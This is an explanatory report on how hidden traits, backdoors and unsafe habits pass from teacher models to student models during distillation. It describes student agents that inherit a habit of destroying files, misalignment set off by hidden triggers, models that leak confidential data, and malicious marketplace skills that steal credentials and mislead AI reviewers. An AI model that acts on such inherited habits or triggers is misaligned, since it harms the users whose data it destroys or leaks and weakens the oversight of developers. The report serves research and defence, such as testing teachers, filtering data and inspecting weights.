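| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 | 0% |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 with a penalty on large weights | 78% |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | All weights | 86% |

Low rank, penalties and more data are all forms of regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples in needlessly complicated ways. Regularization made the student's preference stronger, though one might expect it to protect against such odd side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a small set of number sequences by memorizing them. Memorizing gets harder as the set grows or the student is allowed to change less, so the simplest way to predict the numbers may be to adopt the preference that shaped them. New examples mattered most.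 At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences produced a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800.

The four studies say different things about full fine-tuning, but most of the conflict comes from the amount of data.

| Study | Transfer when all weights are trained |
|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | None, with 10,000 sequences |
| Nief and colleagues | None, with 10,000 sequences |
| Feng and colleagues | Almost none with 25,800 sequences, strong with 500,000 to 1 million |
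| Tang and colleagues | Some, in the small Pythia-160M |

The same explanation settles part of a dispute over optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect in language models needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. They found that with plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients keep the student from picking up the trait. But Nief and colleagues got the effect without an adaptive optimizer, as did Tang and colleagues. Feng and colleagues got it from 100,000 different examples but not from 10,000 repeated ones, with the same number of training steps.

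So low-rank fine-tuning makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it. The theorem and the digit experiment didn't depend on low rank either.

Feng and colleagues report results for each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. But a developer would normally choose the learning rate at which the student best predicts held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose it that way, low-rank students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs stayed weak at every rank.

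### Transfer between different models

Feng and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write one million number sequences while prompted to love cats, and trained both a Qwen and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The effect also crossed to the other model family, but it was much weaker. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

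Tang and colleagues studied this more systematically, using models whose training histories are public. They could vary a model's initial random weights, the order of its pretraining text, its size and its architecture. They trained students on numbers under many settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparable student of an unbiased teacher did. The last column shows how much those students gained over their own controls, in percentage points.

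| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the counts in any row, so no single shared property is necessary for the effect. But the gains between different models are mostly small, and the medians leave out all the students that failed to beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students had become worse at ordinary language. These results contradict the claim that the effect occurs *only* between models with the same base, but fit well with the more modest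 claim that a shared base makes it far stronger.

Tang and colleagues saved copies of Pythia-160M at different points in its pretraining and had each teach the others. Some copies passed on a preference well but were slow to acquire one, and others were the reverse. Swapping the roles of two models could therefore change the result a great deal, so a developer who finds that model A doesn't affect model B has learned little about whether B would affect A.

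A trait can pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a filter first removed from ordinary text any passages that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. The student then continued the remaining passages, and the teacher scored every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In a comparison of models with different training histories, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

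The trait probably passes through these probabilities. Even if the text never contains the word "bear", the teacher gives it a higher probability wherever an animal might come next, and the student learns to do the same. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, the transfer dropped sharply. A little survived between copies of the same model, but almost none did in a similar test with a Pythia-160M teacher and a Pythia-410M student.

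Hidden preferences can pass between model families through filtered answers to everyday questions, apparently because the wording still contains faint hints of them. These answers need different defences from number sequences, in which researchers have found no meaning.

### When a related trait gains more

A student may also end up with a trait that its teacher didn't have. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how each student's preference for all 30 changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the gain is

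$$\text{SL}(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?" Suppose a teacher favours emerald. If its student's probability of answering "emerald" rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, the gain is $\log 2.5=0.92$. If "green" rises from 4% to 16%, its gain is $\log 4=1.39$, so green has gained more. Zhao and Zhong found a case like this, in which numbers from an emerald-loving teacher raised green more than emerald.

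In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and training conditions (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of the 900, at least one such trait came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as a similar colour or an animal of a similar kind. The teacher's trait came first in the other 24.7% of cases, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance among 30 candidates, which suggests that it still had some special influence.

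The two-weight example shows how this can happen, since its student also gained a value of $b$ that the teacher didn't have. Zhao and Zhong's results also partly support the steering-vector explanation. They added each teacher's vector to an untrained model and recorded which answers became more likely. The pattern resembled what students learned from that teacher's data, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings.

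Safety tests that look only for the teacher's known fault are therefore not enough. A student of a flattering teacher might be unreliable in a related way, although Zhao and Zhong tested only simple preferences, and only on teachers and students built from the same base model.

### Large models and ordinary training

The most consistent results for large models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method, so outside researchers can't tell whether it trained those students at low rank. Researchers can control the training of the open models, which range from 160 million to 35 billion parameters, but these give less consistent results.

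Industrial training differs from the experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Developers easily use enough data for preferences to pass to a student. DeepSeek's 800,000 responses from R1, for instance, fall within the range where Feng and colleagues saw this happen under full fine-tuning. But DeepSeek used those responses to train Qwen and Llama models, which have a different base from R1, and the responses didn't consist of one narrow task designed to reveal a single preference. A developer may also mix data from many sources and continue with other kinds of training afterwards, whereas these researchers usually test a student right after it has learned from one biased teacher.

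Merging specialists through on-policy distillation deserves more concern, because the student shares its teachers' base model and also learns from their token probabilities. Tang and colleagues got about 90% as much transfer from a few hundred different passages as from 20,000. But most of their detailed experiments used very small models without chat training, and much of the effect came from the probabilities of animal names. It is still unknown whether a subtler trait would pass between large models this way. Feng and colleagues also don't know whether their findings about regularization apply when a student learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

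Researchers also don't know which harmful traits are simple enough to spread. Dubiński and colleagues worry about models that cheat only when they are likely to get away with it, or that secretly favour some person or government. Those traits are hard to create and measure reliably, so the researchers used backdoors and chess as substitutes. When Feng and colleagues repeated the French backdoor experiment, the trait passed best at ranks 3 to 8 and didn't pass at all under full fine-tuning on 90,740 number sequences. A fully fine-tuned student needed several times as many sequences to acquire a strong preference for cats, so the backdoor may just need more data.

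## Checking the teacher, the lessons and the student

A student can inherit a dangerous habit even after every example of the habit has been removed from its training data, as Dang, Xie and Younis found with agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. Their controls also show that a careless test would have greatly overstated how much the student inherited.

### A habit that survived the filter

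The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on 150 tasks whose correct solution was to delete something, such as an account that was posting spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing files or preparing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "purge", "wipe" and "clean". The researchers trained the student, a fresh copy of the Llama model, on the remaining plans. The student then attempted 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either destroy something or take a reversible step like archiving it.

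The researchers ran these five stages with three random seeds, which control the randomness in training. The filter kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans. One discarded plan was to record the outcome of an incident review by deleting the review file.

In the first test, the student only had to name an action. In a second test, it could look things up before acting, and its tool calls changed a simulated set of files and accounts.

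| Result | Original model | Random control | Format-matched control | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action destructive, without investigating | 1.2% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| First action destructive, with free investigation | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Episode ends with something destroyed | 6.4% | 5.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Both controls are also students. The random control's teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The format-matched control's teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

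The controls matter because fine-tuning changed more than the habit. The original model wrote plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, while the deleting teacher wrote plans of 9 to 14 words with about one call. The control teachers used the same short form. A student that learns this form immediately commits to a single action, which is sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate first, both controls returned almost to the original model's rate, but the deleting teacher's student stayed 20 points above the format-matched control. Those 20 points are the best estimate of what it inherited. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that training models on ordinary agent tasks can make them refuse fewer harmful requests, so researchers who compare a student only with the original model may attribute a general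 effect of training to the teacher.

The three students' rates averaged 35.5% but varied widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A developer who had trained only the second might have concluded that the filter worked. An AI auditor later checked the filtered plans and removed just one. When the second student was retrained without that plan, its rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a destructive plan is unlikely to have made the student more destructive, so the increase mostly shows how much results vary between training runs.

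The habit also passed between larger models. Students with 14 billion parameters chose destruction first on 33.1% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for the original model, and students with 32 billion did so on 22.8%, compared with 6.6%. The evidence is much weaker from TerminalBench, a set of realistic shell tasks, where the habit was to give every user full permission to a file. The student did this first on 2 of the 26 tasks in which it changed permissions (7.7%), and the original model never did. This result comes from a single run, and Dang and colleagues don't base their claim on it.

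### What a filter leaves behind

A filter can leave a pattern across a whole dataset that isn't visible in any single example. In one invented case, a teacher writes 100 plans for each of three harmless tasks.

| Task | Plans that propose deletion | Plans the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | 5 | 95 |
| Update a customer record | 40 | 60 |
| Review old session data | 90 | 10 |

All 165 remaining plans are harmless, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve every one. But the number of plans left for each task shows which tasks led the teacher to propose deleting something. An unbiased teacher would have left about 100 plans for each task.

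The real filter left a pattern like this. Plans survived for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts, whereas the controls kept plans for all 60. If the habit passes through this pattern, filtering the data helps transmit it, but the evidence for that is suggestive at best. In 8 of 10 comparisons, students tended to be more destructive when the filter had discarded more of their teacher's plans, but a strongly biased teacher could cause both. With the 14B and 32B models, the habit still passed even though the filter kept most of the data. The deleting teacher's surviving plans also used less consequential actions than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that copied only those actions should have become more cautious. The researchers could not identify what carried the habit.

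The discard rate is still a useful warning. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting 8B teachers' plans for harmless tasks, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. This number alone would have given a developer good reason to examine the teacher before training a student. A low discard rate is less informative, as the results for the larger models show.

### Testing the teacher first

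A short test on ambiguous tasks would almost certainly have exposed the deleting teacher's fault before anyone spent money training a student. The test has to give the teacher the same instructions it will have when it writes the lessons. Testing the owl-loving teacher without its system prompt would not have revealed its preference for owls.

A test like this can show that a teacher has a trait to pass on, but not how much of it the student will inherit. In a smaller experiment with shell commands, Dang and colleagues trained teachers to fix file permissions with one command. All five biased teachers used it first at least 80% of the time. Their students did so 5% to 55% of the time, in tests of only 20 tasks each.

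Ideally, a developer could predict the inheritance before training the student. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, proposes a measure called coverage for cases where the teacher and student started from the same weights. It compares the teacher's change in weights, $\Delta$, with the student's first training step, $s$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\Delta\cdot s}{\|\Delta\|\,\|s\|}$$

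A coverage of 1 means the student's first step goes in the teacher's direction. In the two-weight example of subliminal learning, the teacher moved by $(1,0)$ and the student's first step was $(0.1,0.1)$, so coverage is $0.1/0.141=0.71$. The student with a different starting point stepped by $(-0.2,-0.2)$, so its coverage is −0.71, and its trait weakened.

In small digit classifiers, coverage predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. It was not a dependable test for language models. Single-word preferences passed through the models' output layers even without a shared starting point, so a low score did not rule out transfer. Madl found no validated pre-training test for any naturally occurring trait.

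A teacher can also pass every sensible test and still produce data that makes a student worse. Zhao and Zhong's student models often picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait, and a teacher with a hidden trigger may behave perfectly until someone happens to use the trigger.

### Recording where the data came from

Two datasets can look equally harmless but have different effects because of how they were made. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 agent trajectories at a time. Some trajectories included harmful actions, such as slowing down another program to free up computing power. Dixit then measured how often the model leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

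| Training trajectories | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions included, then removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful actions included and kept | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The Gemini trajectories that were harmless from the start had the same format and came from the same tasks as the cleaned ones, but they raised the leaking rate about half as much. A reviewer would find no harmful action in either set, but a record of how Gemini produced each set would show the difference.

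These results come from one student model answering one prompt 1,000 times, so they may not hold in other situations. None of the models schemed in a separate group of tests. The difference between Gemini and Claude is also modest, and their confidence intervals nearly overlap. Still, the visible actions don't easily explain the large gap between the cleaned set and the set written as harmless.

A useful record of the training data would include the teacher's version and base model, its instructions, the original tasks, and what each filter removed. If the teacher later turns out to be faulty, the developer can use the record to find every student that learned from it. The record can't reveal a fault that nobody knows about, and when the data comes from an outside supplier, the record is only as reliable as that supplier.

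### A teacher from another family

Choosing a teacher with a different base model greatly weakens subliminal learning from number sequences, but it may be a weaker safeguard for agents. Qwen students taught by the deleting Llama teacher chose a destructive action first on an average of 25.5% of tasks, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen. This is weak evidence that they inherited the habit. The three students scored 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one became much less destructive, and the study has no format-matched control for Qwen. In Llama, learning the clipped style alone added 5.7 points, which could explain much of Qwen's 9.3-point increase. In the shell-command experiment, a Qwen student used the Llama teacher's favourite command first on 45% of tasks and the original Qwen never did, but each test had only 20 tasks.

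Ordinary written answers provide better evidence that traits can pass between model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that students from several families could acquire a teacher's preference even after filters had removed every reference to it. Choosing a teacher from a different family also doesn't prevent the student from copying wrong answers, and a teacher from the student's own family sometimes teaches better.

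### Filters, paraphrases and whole-dataset checks

A verifier can reject a wrong answer, and a word filter can find an explicit deletion. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge also detected every example of several simpler ways of tampering with training data, but none of the data-level defences they tried reliably prevented phantom transfer. The judge failed even when told which preference to look for and how that preference had got into the data. Having another model paraphrase every answer sometimes weakened the preference considerably, but didn't reliably remove it.

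According to Feng and colleagues, however, later investigators found that both people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the data. Recognizing a faint tendency across many answers is easier than deciding which individual answers to remove.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, use this fact to check a whole dataset at once. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, and average the differences:

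$$\Phi(\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(q,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\phi(a)-\phi(a_{\text{clean}}(q))\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $q$ is a prompt, $a$ is the suspect answer, $a_{\text{clean}}(q)$ is the clean answer and $\phi$ does the conversion. The words closest in meaning to $\Phi(\mathcal{D})$ may then indicate the bias.

Averaging reveals a consistent bias because chance differences cancel out and the bias remains. Suppose a bias shifts each answer by 5% of the usual variation between answers, which is too little to notice in one answer. In the average of 10,000 independent answers, chance variation falls to 1% of its usual size, so the shift is five times as large as the noise.

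With a clean version of the teacher for comparison, at least one of the 20 closest words matched the true bias for 97% of the datasets, and a given wrong bias 7% of the time. When the teacher was unknown and other models supplied the clean answers, the figures were 57% and 11%. Each pair of figures comes from the most successful of several variants, so a new dataset might give worse results. The words usually pointed to a broad subject such as religion, and couldn't show whether the teacher was for or against it. Jürß and Liò tested only datasets that came entirely from a teacher with a single bias, and a bias in 2% of a mixed dataset would be much harder to find.

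Paraphrasing also seems to have limits against subliminal learning. Jürß and Liò cite an experiment by Gisler, He and Qiu in which a preference survived faithful paraphrasing and passed even through text that contradicted it.

### Masking the tokens that carry a trait

A more precise approach is to leave the data intact but not train the student on the tokens that carry the trait. Schrodi and colleagues looked for positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. These positions are rare, and masking them removed most of the transfer, according to a summary by Amjith and colleagues. That is good evidence of where the signal lies, at least for number sequences. To use this method as a safeguard, a developer must already suspect a particular trait and have other teachers to compare, so it can't be used to search for an unknown fault.

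Masking the obvious word isn't enough to stop a student from picking up a teacher's preference. Madl trained students to match a teacher's token probabilities but excluded the name of the teacher's favourite company or product. The students' probability for that name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its original value. A model's output layer represents related words in similar ways, so a student that learns to favour the related words also comes to favour the missing one. In one model, Madl stopped this by editing the output layer to separate the name from the related words. Random edits of the same size didn't stop it.

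Madl also tried to block sycophancy by masking words that signalled agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four different audits in two model families did not detect this transfer. Sycophancy depends on the situation, so there is no single word or output to edit.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer who can describe an unwanted trait can ask for it in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction that elicits the trait in front of the training examples, then leave it out when the student is in use. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A student trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often still in capitals.

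Tan and colleagues think the instruction lets the student predict the Spanish from the prompt, so training changes its general behavior less. The same method greatly reduced the broad misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. In a small subliminal-learning test, fine-tuning raised the share of answers naming owls from 10% to 25%, and inoculation prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase. They call this evidence preliminary.

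The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the hidden errors failed to prevent misalignment. For a backdoor, the instruction only had to say that some unusual token triggered bad behaviour. It didn't have to name the token.

The trait may remain in the student and return in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Both harmless instructions in a similar form and instructions with the opposite meaning could bring back the behaviour. Training on the student's own outputs and including written reasoning each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

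*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour returns more strongly the closer a prompt brings the model's internal activations to those of the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicts the effect better than similarity in wording. A newer form of inoculation, which marks bad examples with an invented token, has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that contained the token increased misalignment, and the behaviour often returned even when the prompt negated the instruction.

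Inoculation is still worth considering because it can reduce bad behaviour in everyday use. But a developer who uses it has to test the student with prompts like the ones in training, since a student that passes ordinary tests may still behave badly when given those prompts.

### Testing the student's behaviour

The deleting students would have passed many common tests. Their scores in general knowledge, science and mathematics were close to the original model's. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, their rate of destruction was 0% to 3% in almost every case. The habit of deleting appeared when the instructions left the choice open.

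The number of choices also affected what a test could reveal.

| Reversible alternatives offered | Original model | Student | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 27.6 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 40.7 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 35.7 |

When there was only one alternative to destruction, the original model usually chose destruction, so the student could hardly do worse. The inherited tendency was obvious when there were five alternatives. A good test therefore uses ambiguous tasks on which an ordinary model seldom makes the dangerous choice. It should also let the agent investigate first, and it should compare several trained students with format-matched controls.

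General safety tests can miss differences like this. Dixit's students all did worse than the original model by similar amounts on several standard safety tests, although their leaking rates ranged from 7.3% to 24.9%. Results can also depend on the form of the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

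Behaviour that depends on a trigger is the hardest to find. A tester whose questions contained no female names would have missed the French-language backdoor that Dubiński and colleagues studied. The *Conditional misalignment* experiments show that triggers can arise without anyone planning them. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 22.3%. Another model, trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, gave harmful answers to 8.7% of messages about boredom on a fishing trip and to none about boredom on a road trip. Further training on harmless data can hide this kind of fault. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to code-related cues after 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

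Testers who know where the training data came from can improve these tests by writing prompts that resemble each source. Draganov and colleagues found that automated audits often revealed a simple hidden preference by asking the student directly, but did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

### Reading a trait from the weights

If a developer has access to the student's weights, it may be possible to find a trait without knowing which question to ask. Amjith and colleagues propose a method called the weight lens for students trained by low-rank fine-tuning. For each candidate word $w$, they find the direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents the word in the base model's activations. They then measure how strongly the student's weight changes $\Delta W_m$ push in that direction, adding up the results over all the relevant weight matrices $m$:

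$$s(w)=\sum_m\bigl\|\hat\tau_w^{\top}\Delta W_m\bigr\|^2$$

Here is an invented example with one small matrix. Suppose the directions for "owl" and "table" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and training changed the weights by

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "owl" is $3^2+4^2=25$ and the score for "table" is $0^2+1^2=1$, so the lens picks "owl".

Amjith and colleagues applied the lens to 30 students that had learned from the number sequences of teachers with a favourite animal or colour. Out of 12,688 English words, it ranked the trait first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. The near misses were related words, with "kitten" ranked first for students of a cat-loving teacher and "turquoise" for one whose teacher favoured teal. Ranking only 30 possible answers by the probability each student gave them put the trait first for at most 17 students, while the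 lens put it first for 25 on the same list.

The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student without a trait, so a developer also needs clean students for comparison. When the researchers compared each student's highest score with those of ten clean students, the scores separated students with a trait from clean ones almost perfectly.

This is the most promising check for simple hidden preferences, but its range is narrow. Nearly all of the experiments used one vision-language model, with low-rank fine-tuning and teachers that got their traits from a prompt. "Owl" has an obvious word direction, but it isn't clear what the direction would be for "deletes files when the instructions are vague". A student that misbehaves only in response to a trigger might be even harder to check.

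Madl offers a related tool that compares a student with its base model and flags words whose probability has risen unusually. It works without access to the teacher, but it can detect only traits that pass through the output layer. If it flags nothing, that is no evidence about behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

### Skills from shared registries

Written skills pose a different problem because anyone can read the instructions and scripts in a package, but few users will. *SoK*, a review of research on agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack called ClawHavoc that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, browser passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services.

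Reviewing a skill means reading its bundled scripts as well as its main document, and checking which files, tools and websites it uses. A restocking skill, for example, doesn't need to open a browser's password store. If an AI system does the review, instructions hidden in the skill could mislead the reviewer too, so the reviewer's approval shouldn't be the only protection.

A digital signature lets the user confirm who published a package and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the advice is good. Any update needs a new review, because the approval applies only to the version the reviewer read.

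Jiang and colleagues also discuss trust-tiered execution, in which a skill's permissions depend on how far the user trusts its source. A new inventory skill could first run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with made-up stock records and no passwords. This limits the damage from a malicious script that the reviewer missed, if the script cannot escape the sandbox.

A skill written in good faith can still make a particular agent perform worse, as Anthropic's spreadsheet skill did with some weaker models. The user has to test the agent that will use the skill, both with and without it, and compare the results.

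### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can catch or reduce | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the teacher with its teaching instructions | Habits that appear in the tested situations | Hidden triggers, and related traits that appear only in the student |
| Record the origin of the data | Lessons from a teacher known to be faulty, and harmful data that somebody later cleaned | Unknown faults and false records |
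| Choose a teacher from another family | Traits that depend mainly on a shared base model | Wrong answers, and traits that pass through ordinary wording or token probabilities |
| Filter individual examples | Explicit harmful actions, and errors that a verifier recognizes | Faint traits spread over many examples, and patterns the filter itself creates |
| Paraphrase the data | Some traits that depend on exact wording | Traits that survive rewording |
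| Compare the whole dataset with clean answers | A consistent bias towards some subject | A bias in a small part of the data, and whether the bias is for or against |
| Mask selected tokens | A suspected trait whose carrier tokens are known | Unknown traits, and traits carried by related words or by general behaviour |
| Use inoculation prompts | A trait that the developer can describe | Traits nobody named, and behaviour that returns under similar prompts |
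| Test several students against matched controls | Inherited habits in ambiguous situations | Rare failures and untested triggers |
| Inspect the weights | Simple preferences acquired through low-rank fine-tuning | Complex or conditional behaviour, and any model whose weights are unavailable |
| Review a skill and check its signature | Visible malicious code, and tampering after publication | Subtly bad advice from a genuine publisher |
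| Try the skill in a sandbox | Harm to this agent's performance, and suspicious actions during the trial | Code that waits for real passwords or a later date |

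## Tracking progress and granting responsibility

A student that has passed the checks on its lessons and conduct may be ready for harder tasks, or for its present tasks with less supervision. The developer needs different evidence for each decision. Moving the student from eight items to sixteen in a simulated inventory does almost no harm if it fails, so a rough estimate of its ability is enough. Its first mistake can cost money if it places real orders without asking, so the developer has to know beforehand how often it fails, how bad the failures are, and who will be responsible for them.

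### What the approval covers

An approval has to cover the model, its harness, its written skills and its tools together, because all of them affect what the agent does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it acts no more independently than that level allows, and the outside body would run its own private tests.

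Changing the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. The developer would then have to renew the certificate, although a minor change could go through a faster review.

Liu and Wu's experiments show why such a strict rule makes sense. One of their students improved when it chose skills from a saved library and got worse when the harness gave it the whole library, even though its weights were the same both times.

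An agent with a growing memory is harder to certify because it changes while it works. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent did worse when it stored every attempt than when it stored nothing new. A developer can freeze the memory when approving the agent, or repeat the test after a set number of new entries.

### Estimating what the student has mastered

Tutoring software for people has long had to decide when a learner is ready to move on. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced a method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, that estimates the probability of mastery from a learner's right and wrong answers. As *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* sets out, it uses four probabilities:

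- $P(L_0)$, that the learner knows the skill at the start
- $P(G)$, that a learner who doesn't know the skill guesses correctly
- $P(S)$, that a learner who knows the skill slips and answers wrongly
- $P(T)$, that a learner who doesn't know the skill learns it at each opportunity

If $P(L)$ is the current estimate of mastery, a correct answer changes it to

$$P(L\mid\text{correct})=\frac{P(L)\,(1-P(S))}{P(L)\,(1-P(S))+(1-P(L))\,P(G)}$$

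With a starting estimate of 0.5, a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, this gives

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}=0.82$$

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.11. To account for learning, the method then adds $P(T)$ times one minus the estimate. With $P(T)=0.1$, the estimate after the correct answer rises from 0.82 to 0.84.

The guess and slip probabilities have to stay fairly low. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, a correct answer would *lower* the estimate from 0.5 to 0.45. *KT Learning Lab 1* lists several proposed limits, including Corbett and Anderson's own, which kept the guess probability below 0.3 and the slip probability below 0.1.

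Several of the method's assumptions fail for AI students. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* points out that the method treats a skill as either known or unknown. But a student may be able to restock 12 items and not 16. Other models of learning account for the difficulty of each task. The method also assumes a constant chance of learning, but a model with frozen weights and no memory learns nothing between attempts, then may change abruptly when somebody retrains it or gives it a new skill. Retraining can also weaken skills the model already had.

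Knowledge tracing's most serious problem is that it treats mistakes as random slips. A student that fails whenever some files are in nested folders can pass ten tasks that have no nested folders, and its estimated mastery will approach 100%. Even if every assumption holds, a student that has certainly mastered the skill will still fail one task in ten with a slip probability of 0.1. Knowledge tracing can therefore help to choose the next practice task, but it can't justify letting a student work unsupervised.

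### How many successes support a promise

To justify unsupervised work, a developer can test a claim about the failure rate directly. Suppose the claim is that the student fails less than 1% of the time. A student that fails exactly 1% of independent tasks passes $n$ in a row with probability $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, the run has to be long enough that such a student would complete it at most 5% of the time:

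$$0.99^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.99}\approx298.1$$

The student therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Stricter promises take far more trials, as does allowing a failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

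The developer has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because restarting the count after every failure would eventually pass almost any student. Testing many candidates causes a similar problem. If ten students each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through 299 trials without a failure is about 40%.

The test also rejects many good students. A student with a failure rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the promise but has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good students.

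Similar tasks count for less because a student that passes one will probably pass the others. If the trials come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, a rough estimate of the number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a student attempts each of 30 inventories ten times and never fails. If results on the same inventory have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 successes count as about 55 independent ones, which support only a claim that the student fails less than about 5% of the time. If the student always gets the same result on the same inventory, the successes count as 30, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to nearly 10%. Renaming the items in an inventory doesn't make it a new independent trial. The tasks also have to represent the work the student will do.

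### Serious failures behind a good average

A success rate counts every failure equally. Suppose one student leaves 4% of inventories unfinished and reports each one, which costs $5 in staff time. Another fails only 1% of the time, but each failure is a $10,000 order for unwanted stock. Over 1,000 jobs, the first student's failures cost $200 and the second's cost $100,000. Nobody should let the second student place orders, even though its success rate is higher.

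A developer therefore needs a separate limit for serious failures and separate tests for the situations that could cause them, because an ordinary random sample may include too few of those situations. Dang and colleagues' students, for example, had a habit of deleting that appeared when the instructions were ambiguous. To catch a habit like this, a developer would have to include many ambiguous tasks and report those results separately.

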